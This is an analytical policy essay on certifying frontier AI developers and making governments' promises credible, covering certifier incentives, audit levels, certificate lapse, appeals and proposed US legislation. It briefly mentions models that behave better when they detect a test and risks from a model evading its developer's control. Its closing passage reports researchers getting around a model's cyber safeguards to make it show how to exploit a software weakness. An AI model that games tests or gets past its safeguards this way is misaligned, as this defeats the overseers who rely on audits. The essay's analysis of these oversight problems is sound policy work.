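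The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which mattered most, though they have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. The changes also did nothing about the plants that filed no audit, roughly 30% in each group. Engineers can return to the same pipe a few days later, but someone rechecking an AI model needs the exact version, settings and tools that the certifier tested, so a promisor should require the developer to preserve them.

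### Can developers choose their own certifier?

LawAI (the Institute for Law & AI) objects that the leading proposals for IVOs repeat the old Gujarat arrangement, in which the inspected party chooses and pays the inspector. The proposals grew out of the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield's idea that governments should license competing private regulators and set the safety outcomes they must achieve. Competition is meant to keep standards current, but certifiers compete for developers' business, and developers may prefer a certifier whose test is easy to pass.

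The problem could be worse in AI than in Gujarat. A certifier with five frontier developers as clients might lose a fifth of its income by offending one. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* notes that many organisations now assessing AI are small and vulnerable to this kind of dependence.

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk has to pay the resulting claims, so it has a financial reason to assess that risk accurately. A separate LawAI post, whose author works for an AI insurance start-up, adds that insurers profit from reducing risk after they have sold a policy. Car insurers, for example, offer safety training and monitor how customers drive.

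Relying on compulsory insurance instead of a certifier has two problems. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers can't price the risk because they cannot see which models their customers are running or whether the claimed safeguards exist. It recommends licensing IVOs to supply that information, but someone would still have to choose the IVOs. Insurers also have little reason to care how large a catastrophe is, because an insurer whose policy pays out at most $1 billion loses the same amount whether the harm is $1 billion or $100 billion. Compulsory insurance could be a useful second check on everyday harms, but a government worried about biological weapons still needs a certifier.

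Supporters of IVOs reply that safeguards can keep developer-paid certifiers honest. Fathom, the sponsor of SB 813, wants governments to license certifiers under rules on conflicts of interest and financial independence. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* also argues that verification should be compulsory for catastrophic risks, and leaves open whether there should be one IVO or several. These rules are worth having, but more than a quarter of auditors' readings in Gujarat were false passes even though the state already licensed its auditors, rotated them and threatened to strike them off.

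Another possible safeguard is to make careless certifiers legally liable. Edelman proposed this for the worst mistakes, noting that TRUSTe's own terms told users not to rely on its certificates. Liability would work best for failures that a court can trace to a particular omission, and badly for disasters, because a small certifier would go bankrupt long before it had paid for the harm. A government could also require certifiers to carry insurance, but the same limits on what insurers will cover would apply.

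Rechecks have the best evidence behind them, although the Gujarat experiment tested them only as part of a package. They are also affordable in frontier AI because there are few developers. A public testing body could repeat a few important tests in every certification, instead of sampling one in five. If rechecks are frequent and the fee is fixed, it matters less that developers pay. Developers should still not choose the certifier, because a developer that can replace a strict certifier can get lenient treatment without a bribe.

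### SAFA, the industry's own body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up an organisation that could approve certifiers for the whole industry. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that work on a standards body had begun, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported its provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The companies were proceeding without government oversight and hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of early December 2026, it did not appear to have launched.

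The fullest account of the plan is 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. It reports that SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents and accredit independent auditors, but that its planners had not settled whether it should test models itself. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) adds that SAFA would turn the three companies' public safety commitments into practical benchmarks. That could be valuable, because a certifier can't judge whether a company has kept a vague promise.

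*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that SAFA is modeled on Finra. SAFA would be weaker than this comparison suggests, because American law requires most stockbrokers to belong to Finra and a federal agency supervises it, while SAFA would have neither legally required membership nor agency supervision. Hassabis's July proposal at least included government backing.

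A joint body could stop individual developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, particularly if it assigned the auditors. Rivals also have some reason to make sure none of them passes too easily. But all three founders would benefit from an easy standard, and auditors would depend on the founders' organisation for accreditation, which a strict auditor might risk losing. SAFA would need a board that the companies could not dismiss, and an outside body with the power to overrule it.

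Other developers have the opposite worry, that the founders will write a standard which keeps competitors out. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be in the first round of assessments, but that SAFA's standards could apply to them later. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports a similar concern from Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission. When Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that labs could coordinate on safety, Ferguson warned that it could be seen as "moat digging".

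Elon Musk has suggested that leading American and Chinese developers test one another's models before release, Rubio-Licht reports. Rivals have the expertise and a motive to find faults. However, a few companies that test one another repeatedly could trade lenient reports, and none would want to show a competitor its best work. It would be safer to let rivals send evidence of faults to a certifier, which would be required to investigate.

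### Assigning the certifier and paying it

For frontier AI, the best arrangement is probably for a public body to assign certifiers from an approved list and pay them from a levy on developers. The body should choose at random among certifiers with the right expertise and no recent business with the developer. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They include staff of several organisations that assess AI or promote independent verification, so they have an interest in the growth of auditing, but this rule would restrict their own careers.

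Random assignment does little if only two or three certifiers can do the work, so rechecks matter more until there are more certifiers. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's transparency law for frontier developers, concludes that the state will need to strengthen its system for evaluating AI.

The levy should not depend on the result, and the certifier's fee has to cover the full cost of the work. Gujarat's auditors could not have afforded to take honest measurements at the old prices. If a government sets a low fee to please developers, certifiers will issue certificates without doing proper checks.

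Paying certifiers extra for each unsafe developer they catch can fail, and *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a formal model to show why. In the model, private regulators decide whether to invest in good testing, and AI companies see that choice before deciding whether to work safely. Some companies work safely only when they face a regulator that tests well.

A simplified example with invented figures shows the problem. Suppose careful testing costs a certifier $1 million more than careless testing, and the government pays certifiers $2 million for each unsafe developer they catch. If a certifier tests carefully, its developers work safely to avoid being caught, so it earns no reward to cover the extra $1 million. A careless certifier also catches nobody, but it doesn't have that extra expense. Certifiers therefore stop investing in careful testing, and developers stop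 being careful.

Bova and colleagues recommend paying certifiers unless the government finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught. In the example, the good certifier now earns $2 million and keeps $1 million after costs. The careless one earns nothing once the government discovers what it missed.

The scheme depends on the government finding the misses. If it finds only 40% of them, the careless certifier expects to keep $1.2 million, more than the good one. To make good testing worthwhile again, the government would have to recheck more often or raise the payment above $2.5 million. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme needs a government able to monitor the market closely. They also assume that it can compel every company to use a private regulator. Because their model pairs companies with regulators, it leaves out the danger that developers will shop for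 a lenient one.

Penalising only missed dangers would also push certifiers to refuse any developer they had doubts about. Gujarat partly avoided this problem by rewarding auditors for agreeing with the rechecks rather than for reporting unfavourable findings. An AI scheme could likewise deduct part of a certifier's fee when a recheck shows that a refusal was clearly wrong.

### What the certifier may inspect

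A certifier can't find what the developer is able to hide. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The higher the level, the less the auditor relies on the company's word.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely what the company provides, mainly about one system | The best existing practice, proposed as a baseline for frontier AI |
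| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and a broader look at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still, about both systems and internal processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Auditors need more access at higher levels. Depending on the audit, this might include the model's inner workings, details of its training, records of how the company divides its computing power, minutes of safety decisions and interviews with staff. Developers have good reasons to protect some of this, but they could let a few auditors read it on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, as companies already do with prospective buyers.

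A promisor should match the audit level to the reward. An AAL-1 audit may be enough for a seal that helps a developer sell an office assistant. It is too weak a basis for permitting the release of a model that might help someone build a weapon, because the auditor would have to trust the company about whether it had tested the full-strength version. If a law required AAL-4 today, nobody could meet the requirement.

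Amodei announced in September that Anthropic would give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. This should let them see how the company makes decisions as well as what it releases. But people who work beside a company's staff for years may come to share their outlook. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who think that auditors can't remain impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Embedded evaluators should therefore rotate, and someone who has never worked inside the company should sign the certificate.

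### Certifying the company or the model

Aviation regulators approve both the design of an aircraft and the manufacturer's system for building it. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration gives these approvals separately. Both are needed because either a bad design or bad manufacturing can make an aircraft unsafe.

A certificate for an AI model gives customers specific information about the product but leaves out much of the danger. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can do harm without being released, and that the company's security and internal decisions need checking too. Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that the same model can be safe or harmful depending on who uses it and which safeguards surround it. A model may also behave better in a test than in use if it detects the test.

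A certificate for the company covers these matters, but a company with a good process can still release a bad model. Customers may also assume that every product of a certified company is safe, a misunderstanding like the one over the TRUSTe seal. A frontier developer should need a company certificate, renewed perhaps every year, and a separate certificate for each major model and the safeguards it runs with. A buyer of a less powerful product could accept the model certificate alone.

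### When an update ends the certificate

Developers change their models often, so a certificate can be out of date within days. Suppose a full assessment takes six weeks and a developer changes its model every two weeks. The developer would never hold a valid certificate if every change voided it, but if no change did, the developer could get a harmless version certified and then sell a dangerous one under the same name.

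Brundage and colleagues recommend that each finding list the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. They would combine occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as management, with automatic monitoring of things that change fast and a fresh review after a major release or a serious incident. For a frontier model, the certificate could lapse in these cases:

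- The developer trains the model further and its score on a dangerous-capability test rises by more than a stated margin.
- The developer weakens or removes a safeguard that the certifier relied on.
- The model gets new tools or permissions, such as the ability to run code on other people's computers.
- A fixed period passes, perhaps six months, even if nothing else has changed.

For smaller changes, the developer could run an agreed set of automatic tests and send the results to the certifier.

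Safety fixes need separate treatment, because a developer would have a reason to postpone fixing a jailbreak if the fix voided its certificate. The developer should be able to install the fix at once and keep its certificate while the certifier checks that the fix works and breaks nothing else. It would also need warning of a routine expiry in time to book the next assessment. If the certifier is late through no fault of the developer, a short automatic extension is fairer than a gap in certification, provided nobody has found a new danger.

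### Revocation and appeal

Certifiers dislike revoking certificates, because each revocation loses them a client and draws attention to an earlier mistake. TRUSTe's record shows how rare revocation can be. The certifier should have the power to suspend or revoke a certificate, since it knows the developer best, but a public body should have that power too. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw a certifier's accreditation. It would be modelled on the non-profit board that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

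When a certifier loses its accreditation, someone must decide what happens to the certificates it has already issued. In Gujarat, the rules allowed the regulator to void all of a dishonest auditor's reports, and Ball's safe harbour has a similar rule. Such a rule can make sense where developers choose their certifier, but not where a public body assigned it and the developer had no say. In that case, the public body should recheck the affected models, starting with the most dangerous, and leave each certificate in force for a limited time unless the recheck finds a serious fault.

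A developer that fails certification needs a way to challenge mistakes. Brundage and colleagues would give companies a structured chance to correct factual errors without letting them influence the conclusions. After that, the developer should be able to appeal to assessors who took no part in the decision. It should not be able to start afresh with a different certifier, since that would let it shop around, which random assignment was meant to prevent. Every application, including any that the developer withdraws, should go on a register that later certifiers can read.

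Appeals can also let cheats through. Suppose a certifier passes 90% of compliant developers and 20% of cheats, and every refused developer appeals. If the appeal panel corrects 70% of the wrongful refusals, the pass rate for compliant developers rises to 97%. But if it also overturns 10% of the correct refusals, the pass rate for cheats rises to 28%. The gap between the two rates, which is developers' reason to comply, shrinks from 70 percentage points to 69. Appeals are still worth having because they make the scheme more attractive to honest developers. But the panel needs the same access and expertise as the certifier, since a panel that looked only at the paperwork would mostly help developers with good lawyers.

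## Making the promise credible

The scheme can fail even if the certifier judges every developer correctly, because the promisor decides what to do with the result. For the promise to be credible, a developer must expect to get the reward if it complies and to lose it if it doesn't. In the earlier calculation, doubt that the promisor will deliver the reward lowers q, a compliant developer's chance of getting it, while doubt that the promisor will refuse a cheat raises a, the cheat's chance.

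Developers may doubt that officials will let careful developers release their models, or that they will block careless ones. A measure that removes one doubt can make the other worse. For example, a law that makes it very hard for officials to block a model reassures careless developers as much as careful ones.

### The temptation to ask for more

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) explains why a well-meaning government may still break its promises. The best policy to announce today may not be the best one to carry out once people have acted on the announcement, a problem economists call time inconsistency. For example, a government promises inventors temporary monopolies, called patents, so that they will invent things. Once an invention exists, the public would be better off if anyone could make it cheaply, so the government is tempted to cancel the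 patent. Inventors who expect this won't do the work.

A promise to an AI developer can fail in the same way. In the earlier example, safeguards cost $400 million, access after a normal delay is worth $900 million, and staying out is worth $300 million. Suppose, for simplicity, that a compliant developer is certain to be approved.

1. The promisor offers access in return for the safeguards. Complying is worth 900 − 400 = 500, so the developer prefers it to staying out.
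2. The developer spends the 400 and can't get it back.
3. The promisor asks for further safeguards that cost 500. The developer compares 900 − 500 = 400 with the 300 it would earn by leaving, and agrees.
4. The developer ends up with 900 − 400 − 500 = 0. It would have done better never to join.

A developer that foresees step 3 will stop at step 1, so the promisor gets no safeguards. This can happen even if everyone is honest, since the official who asks for more may sincerely want a safer model and may not be the person who made the offer. The promisor could also keep the same conditions but give less in return, for example by approving the model for fewer customers.

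Some later demands are justified, because new dangers appear. The notice periods and scheduled reviews described earlier help developers tell these demands from opportunistic ones.

### Models too valuable to refuse

Kydland and Prescott also described the opposite failure. A government announces that it will not build flood defences for houses on a flood plain. People build there anyway because they expect the government to protect the houses once there are enough of them. The threat fails because carrying it out would hurt the government too.

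By the time a certifier reports a problem with a frontier model, the developer may have spent billions of dollars on it, and banks, hospitals and the armed forces may be waiting to use it. A government that expects refusal to cost the country $20 billion, and approval to cause $10 billion in harm on average, will be tempted to approve the model.

Even a moderate chance of a waiver can remove the incentive to comply. Suppose officials in the earlier example sometimes overrule the certifier and approve a developer it refused. If developers think the chance of a waiver is above about 37%, they do better by cheating than by complying, however good the certifier is.

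The evidence on whether the US government would refuse a valuable model is mixed. President Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI down as "negative forces", according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. But in June the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, which shows that it can refuse. Officials had a specific safeguard failure in mind, but because the government had also banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February, other developers may suspect that the company's standing with the administration mattered too. That suspicion weakens the promise both to reward compliance and to penalise violations, because developers would expect their treatment to depend on whether the administration favours them, regardless of whether they comply.

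### Laws and contracts

A government can make its promise more reliable by putting it in a statute, which is harder to undo than an executive order. A new president can cancel an executive order in a day, while repealing a law takes both houses of Congress and usually the president's signature. But a statute does not bind a later Congress, and officials can weaken it without repealing it by leaving the reviewing agency short of staff or taking years to write the rules on which the reward depends. A law that promises that a model can be released after a test is also of little use if another agency can block it under a different power.

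A contract gives the developer a claim to damages if the government breaks its promise. The Supreme Court confirmed in the *Winstar* case of 1996 that the government can owe damages even when a change in the law caused the breach. However, American courts do not treat a contract as giving up the government's power to regulate unless it does so in unmistakable terms. A lawsuit can also outlast the commercial life of a frontier model. Most federal purchasing contracts also let the government cancel for its own convenience. The supplier then recovers its costs and some profit for the work it has done, but not the profit it expected from the rest.

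Damages also protect only the compliant developer. If the government rewards a company that didn't comply, neither party to the contract has a reason to complain. Someone else, such as a competitor that paid for its own safeguards, has to be able to object. Losing bidders for US government contracts can already protest an award, and a certification scheme could give certified developers a similar right.

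### Deadlines for drug reviews

Whoever makes a promise can break it without openly refusing to keep it, by delaying. In the 1980s, American drug companies often waited more than two years for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to decide on a new medicine. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay fees that fund more reviewers, and the FDA commits to target times in return. Its goal is now to decide on 90% of standard applications within ten months and 90% of priority applications within six. For novel drugs, these periods start after a 60-day check that the application is complete. The fee for an application with clinical data is more than $4 million.

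The General Accounting Office found that the median approval time for standard novel drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. Much of this improvement probably came from the extra reviewers, so a deadline without funding might have achieved far less. Congress also has to renew the fees every five years, which gives the FDA a reason to care about its record.

The FDA promises only to decide by the deadline, and it can still refuse the drug or ask for another trial. The deadline therefore protects a company from delay but not from a tougher standard. If the FDA misses the deadline, the company still cannot sell the drug. The American AI Security Act described earlier would go further by letting a developer deploy its model if the National Security Agency missed its deadline. A missed deadline then would not hurt the developer, but an understaffed agency would approve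 dangerous models by default.

Deadlines may also make reviewers careless. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed the data, but Carpenter and other colleagues reported a similar pattern in a later analysis. An AI testing body could reduce this risk if it were allowed one short extension and had to publish its reason for using it.

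### Insulated agencies and staged rewards

When politicians might be tempted to make a decision for political gain, governments often leave it to an agency that politicians don't directly control. This is why many countries let an independent central bank set interest rates. An AI regulator would have less to gain from approving a popular model or punishing an unpopular company if it had its own funding and the president could dismiss its board members only for misconduct. Independence is therefore one of the few ways to support both halves of the promise.

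Politicians can take away an agency's independence. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed both Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission without alleging misconduct, although the commission's founding law allows dismissal only for cause. An independent agency also needs a budget from Congress, and it can reverse its position on a standard as easily as a minister can.

A promisor can instead reduce what either side could lose by delivering the reward in stages. Suppose the developer spends the 400 in four instalments of 100 and gets a quarter of the access, worth 225, after each one. If the promisor breaks its promise, the developer has then spent at most 100 without reward. A developer that stops complying loses the remaining stages. Access to a model is fairly easy to divide, because a developer can open the model to a few trusted companies before opening it to everyone.

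However, some safety costs can't be spread across stages, such as the cost of a secure data centre, which is no use when only partly built. Some rewards can't be divided either, such as permission to publish a model's weights. The promisor would also have nothing left to offer after the last stage, so it should hold back something of continuing value, such as faster review of the next model.

### The pneumococcal vaccine fund

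Setting the money aside beforehand works well when the reward is cash. In the 2000s, pneumococcal disease, which includes pneumonia and meningitis, killed hundreds of thousands of young children a year, mostly in poor countries. Drug companies were reluctant to build vaccine factories to supply those countries because they had reason to expect that, once the factories existed, buyers would push the price down to the cost of making each dose. This is the same problem as step 3 above.

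In 2007 Italy, the United Kingdom, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines through an advance market commitment. A company that joined promised to supply vaccine for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose. In return it received an extra $3.50 on its early doses until its share of the fund ran out. Pfizer and GSK each began by offering 30 million doses a year, 15% of the annual target of 200 million, so each qualified for 15% of the fund, or $225 million. That covered the extra $3.50 on about 64 million of the 300 million doses each had promised over the ten years.

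The six donors signed binding agreements with the World Bank, which took over the duty to pay. This meant the companies did not have to trust the donors to keep their promise for a decade. An independent committee decided whether a vaccine met the published requirements, so the donors could not quietly raise the standard or approve a poor vaccine from a favoured company.

More than 150 million children had been immunised by the time Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reviewed the results in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020), and they estimated that this had saved about 700,000 lives. Poor countries also adopted the vaccine faster than they adopted the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such fund. But Pfizer and GSK had nearly finished developing their vaccines when the terms were settled, so the money probably paid for factories and supply more than research. The medical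 charity Médecins Sans Frontières complained that the fund had overpaid two rich companies. A third supplier, the Serum Institute of India, later entered with a cheaper vaccine.

A government could copy this arrangement for purchases of certified AI models or for a prize. For permission to deploy, which can't be held in a bank, it could deposit compensation instead. For example, a fund could pay a certified developer a fixed sum for every week that a review overran. The sum would be small compared with the revenue from a frontier model, but having to pay it might embarrass the agency enough to change its behavior.

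### Reputation, and the promise of EU membership

A promisor that deals with developers repeatedly has a further reason to keep its word, since breaking it makes the next offer less attractive to all of them. Suppose officials would gain the equivalent of $100 million by breaking a promise, but would then lose $30 million a year in cooperation. Officials who expect to be in charge for ten years would lose $300 million, so they will keep the promise, while those who expect to leave in two years would lose only $60 million and will break it. Reputation also deters a promisor only if developers can see how it treated others, which is difficult when the terms are secret, as they are in the framework under the June executive order.

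The European Union had a reputation to protect when it offered membership to the former communist countries of Central and Eastern Europe. In *Governance by Conditionality* (2004), Frank Schimmelfennig and Ulrich Sedelmeier compared how these countries responded to the EU's demands and found that a credible prospect of membership, conditional on adopting the rules, mattered most. Before the EU made such an offer, countries adopted its rules unevenly. Afterwards they adopted thousands of pages of market regulation, including costly parts, and domestic opposition mostly affected how quickly they did it.

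A candidate country's compliance depended on how much it would hurt the government politically, especially for rules on democracy and minority rights. Complying would have weakened the hold on power of Vladimír Mečiar's government in Slovakia, and it did not comply. In 1997 the EU left Slovakia out of the first group of countries it chose for negotiations. Mečiar lost office after the 1998 election, the next government made the changes, and Slovakia joined in 2004 with its neighbours. The EU's refusal was credible because it lost little by leaving out a small country, and Slovakia's later admission showed that a country that changed course would be let in.

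These comparisons cover only a few countries, and the governments with the best prospects of joining the EU were often those most willing to reform anyway, so the promise may have changed less than it appears. The EU was also in an unusually strong position because its candidates had few alternatives, whereas a frontier developer may have other markets and a government that is afraid to lose it. Still, the Slovak case suggests that a more credible promise will not persuade a developer to accept a safety condition that would destroy its business, as a ban on open weights might.

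The EU's experience after enlargement shows the risk of delivering the whole reward at once. The EU can suspend a member's voting rights or withhold money, but it can't expel a member. It has struggled to influence Hungary on judicial independence, where it had much more leverage while Hungary was waiting to join.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has proposed a law that would limit who can block an AI model, and on what grounds. According to CNA, Politico reported in October 2026 that the company had been showing a draft to members of Congress. Under the proposal, the government could block a model's release or use only to prevent a foreseeable, imminent disaster that threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control.

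Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill under which outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each developer. They would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. Only Commerce could then act, by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending it.

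Competing bills would give officials more direct power. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) covers a third proposal, which would also fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

| Proposal | Who could halt a model | When |
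|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the request of Commerce | Foreseeable, imminent risk above the stated size, from one of three causes |
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Homeland Security Department, after consulting other officials | After certain serious incidents |

Anthropic's draft would make delivery more credible than the other two would. A developer would know which department to satisfy, and a judge with life tenure has little to gain from punishing a company that has annoyed the White House. The draft also deals with overlapping powers. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this protection after its experience in June, but other developers would benefit from it too.

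The threat to careless developers would be weaker. A judge would need evidence that a very large harm was close, and Anthropic itself has found such evidence hard to get. When it revised its safety policy in February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Such a model might be dangerous, but Commerce probably couldn't prove it in court. If the department didn't want to try, nobody else in the federal government could try.

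The draft also seems to give the government less power than Anthropic proposed in June. Anthropic's (2026) framework, on which the company says the bill is based, offered lawmakers a range of options. Under one, an agency could seek to stop a developer from deploying further models if the developer had skipped a required evaluation or had not given the evaluator enough time or access. Such a failure is much easier to prove than imminent disaster, and developers know beforehand how to avoid it. Anthropic also suggested that the agency hold equally capable models to the same standard, and that an emergency restriction could take effect at once but lapse if a court did not uphold it within a set period.

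Those parts of the framework would be worth restoring. If an agency can act when an evaluation is missing or inadequate, it does not have to prove how likely a catastrophe is, and a court can still protect developers from harassment by reviewing the agency's decision afterwards. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA.

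### Promises made before a new Congress

Any promise the federal government makes now has to survive a change in control of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won both chambers in that month's elections, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They take over in January 2027. President Trump can veto their bills until he leaves office in January 2029, and neither majority is large enough to override a veto without Republican votes.

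The administration's promises have therefore become less reliable. A developer that joins the voluntary federal review hoping for light regulation has no assurance from Congress, which writes the laws. Incoming Democratic committee chairs have also promised to investigate AI companies and the White House's ties to the industry, so a private understanding with officials might become a liability.

Divided government makes a new statute harder to pass but also harder to repeal, because both parties will usually have agreed to it. A developer should therefore trust a modest law that both parties supported more than a generous executive order. No such law exists yet. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cites sources who said in September that the bill from Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Congress had still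 not passed comprehensive AI legislation at the start of December.

The dispute over state laws shows how quickly an offer can change while Congress debates it. Developers want a federal law to preempt (override) state AI rules so that they have only one set to follow. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such state rules from a budget bill. The administration then tried to discourage state laws by executive order. In Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

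The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Lori Trahan, the Democrat who co-wrote the bill, published an outline of a version that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the change. Under her version, a company that had supported the bill's audits in exchange for a single national rulebook would still be audited but could also face stricter state laws.

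There are good reasons for the new version. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) argued that an earlier House draft's sweeping override of state laws made an otherwise strong bill harmful on balance. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to a three-year freeze on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). But a promise of preemption has uncertain value for developers until Congress passes it, and nobody should count it as part of a reward before then.

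States may be unable to keep their promises, because a federal law could override the schemes in California and Connecticut that let developers use an audit as evidence in court. Both schemes are voluntary, so a ban on new state obligations might not affect them, but a developer deciding whether to pay for an audit can't be sure. Congress could remove the doubt with a clause preserving any legal benefit a developer had already earned under state law.

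### Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause

Developers can go back on their promises too. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was the first company policy built on if-then commitments, and eleven other companies later adopted similar ones. Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge.

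Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives competition as the main reason not to pause alone. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME, as quoted by Futurism, that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

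Anthropic adds that its capability thresholds turned out to be ambiguous, that the federal government had been slow to act on safety, and that no company could meet some of the higher requirements alone. It cites a RAND report that found security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the requirements to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

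Another reason, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a very expensive safeguard or a pause. They also point out that the pledge had always been weaker than it looked, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protections. They had already thought a pause unlikely, and they prefer an honest policy to a commitment the company wouldn't keep.

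Critics reply that people had relied on the pledge. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it needed to break the old rule. But he argues that employees had described the policy to outsiders as binding and that the company benefited from that impression. He also argues that Anthropic has made future agreements harder, between labs and with governments. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic failed to correct the impression, and they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

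Neither side of the argument thinks Anthropic would have kept the pledge whatever the sacrifice. Anthropic faced a problem of time inconsistency. A promise to pause was easy to make in 2023, when it brought trust and recruits and no pause was near, but it became harder to keep as the higher thresholds approached. Anthropic could also rewrite the promise without anyone else's consent, and by July it had issued four further versions of the policy.

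The new policy still contains some conditional promises. Anthropic says it will delay a highly capable model if it has a significant lead and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also says that if it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their protections, and delay until it does. No company can easily inspect its rivals, but a certification scheme could supply that evidence. The second promise resembles the voluntary agreements that Han and colleagues modelled, which took effect only if both developers joined. But Anthropic decides for itself whether its conditions are met, and a single uncertified rival could release it from the second promise.

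A promisor should therefore not reward a pledge that the developer can edit. It can copy the developer's current safeguards into the terms of the reward, and require the developer to give notice and get the certifier's agreement before weakening any of them. If competitors pull ahead without similar protections, the developer can ask the promisor to change the terms, but must publicly explain why it needs the change.

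## Withholding access and giving it back

Terms like these have little effect unless whoever offers them acts when a developer breaks them. The usual response is to withhold access, but this also cuts off customers who did nothing wrong. Other developers study each case to learn what officials punish. In the summer of 2026, the US government held back two frontier models, one after its release and one before.

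### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of trusted organisations that use Anthropic's models to find and fix software weaknesses. Anthropic says it doubled the number of people working on cybersecurity safeguards in the month before the launch. An official quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* said Anthropic had turned down a government request to pause the release.

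On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to immediately cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check each user's nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. In Transformer's view, officials knew this would happen and wanted the model off the market altogether.

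The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software weaknesses and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit one. Officials feared that people without approval could reach the model's most dangerous abilities. One said the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences.

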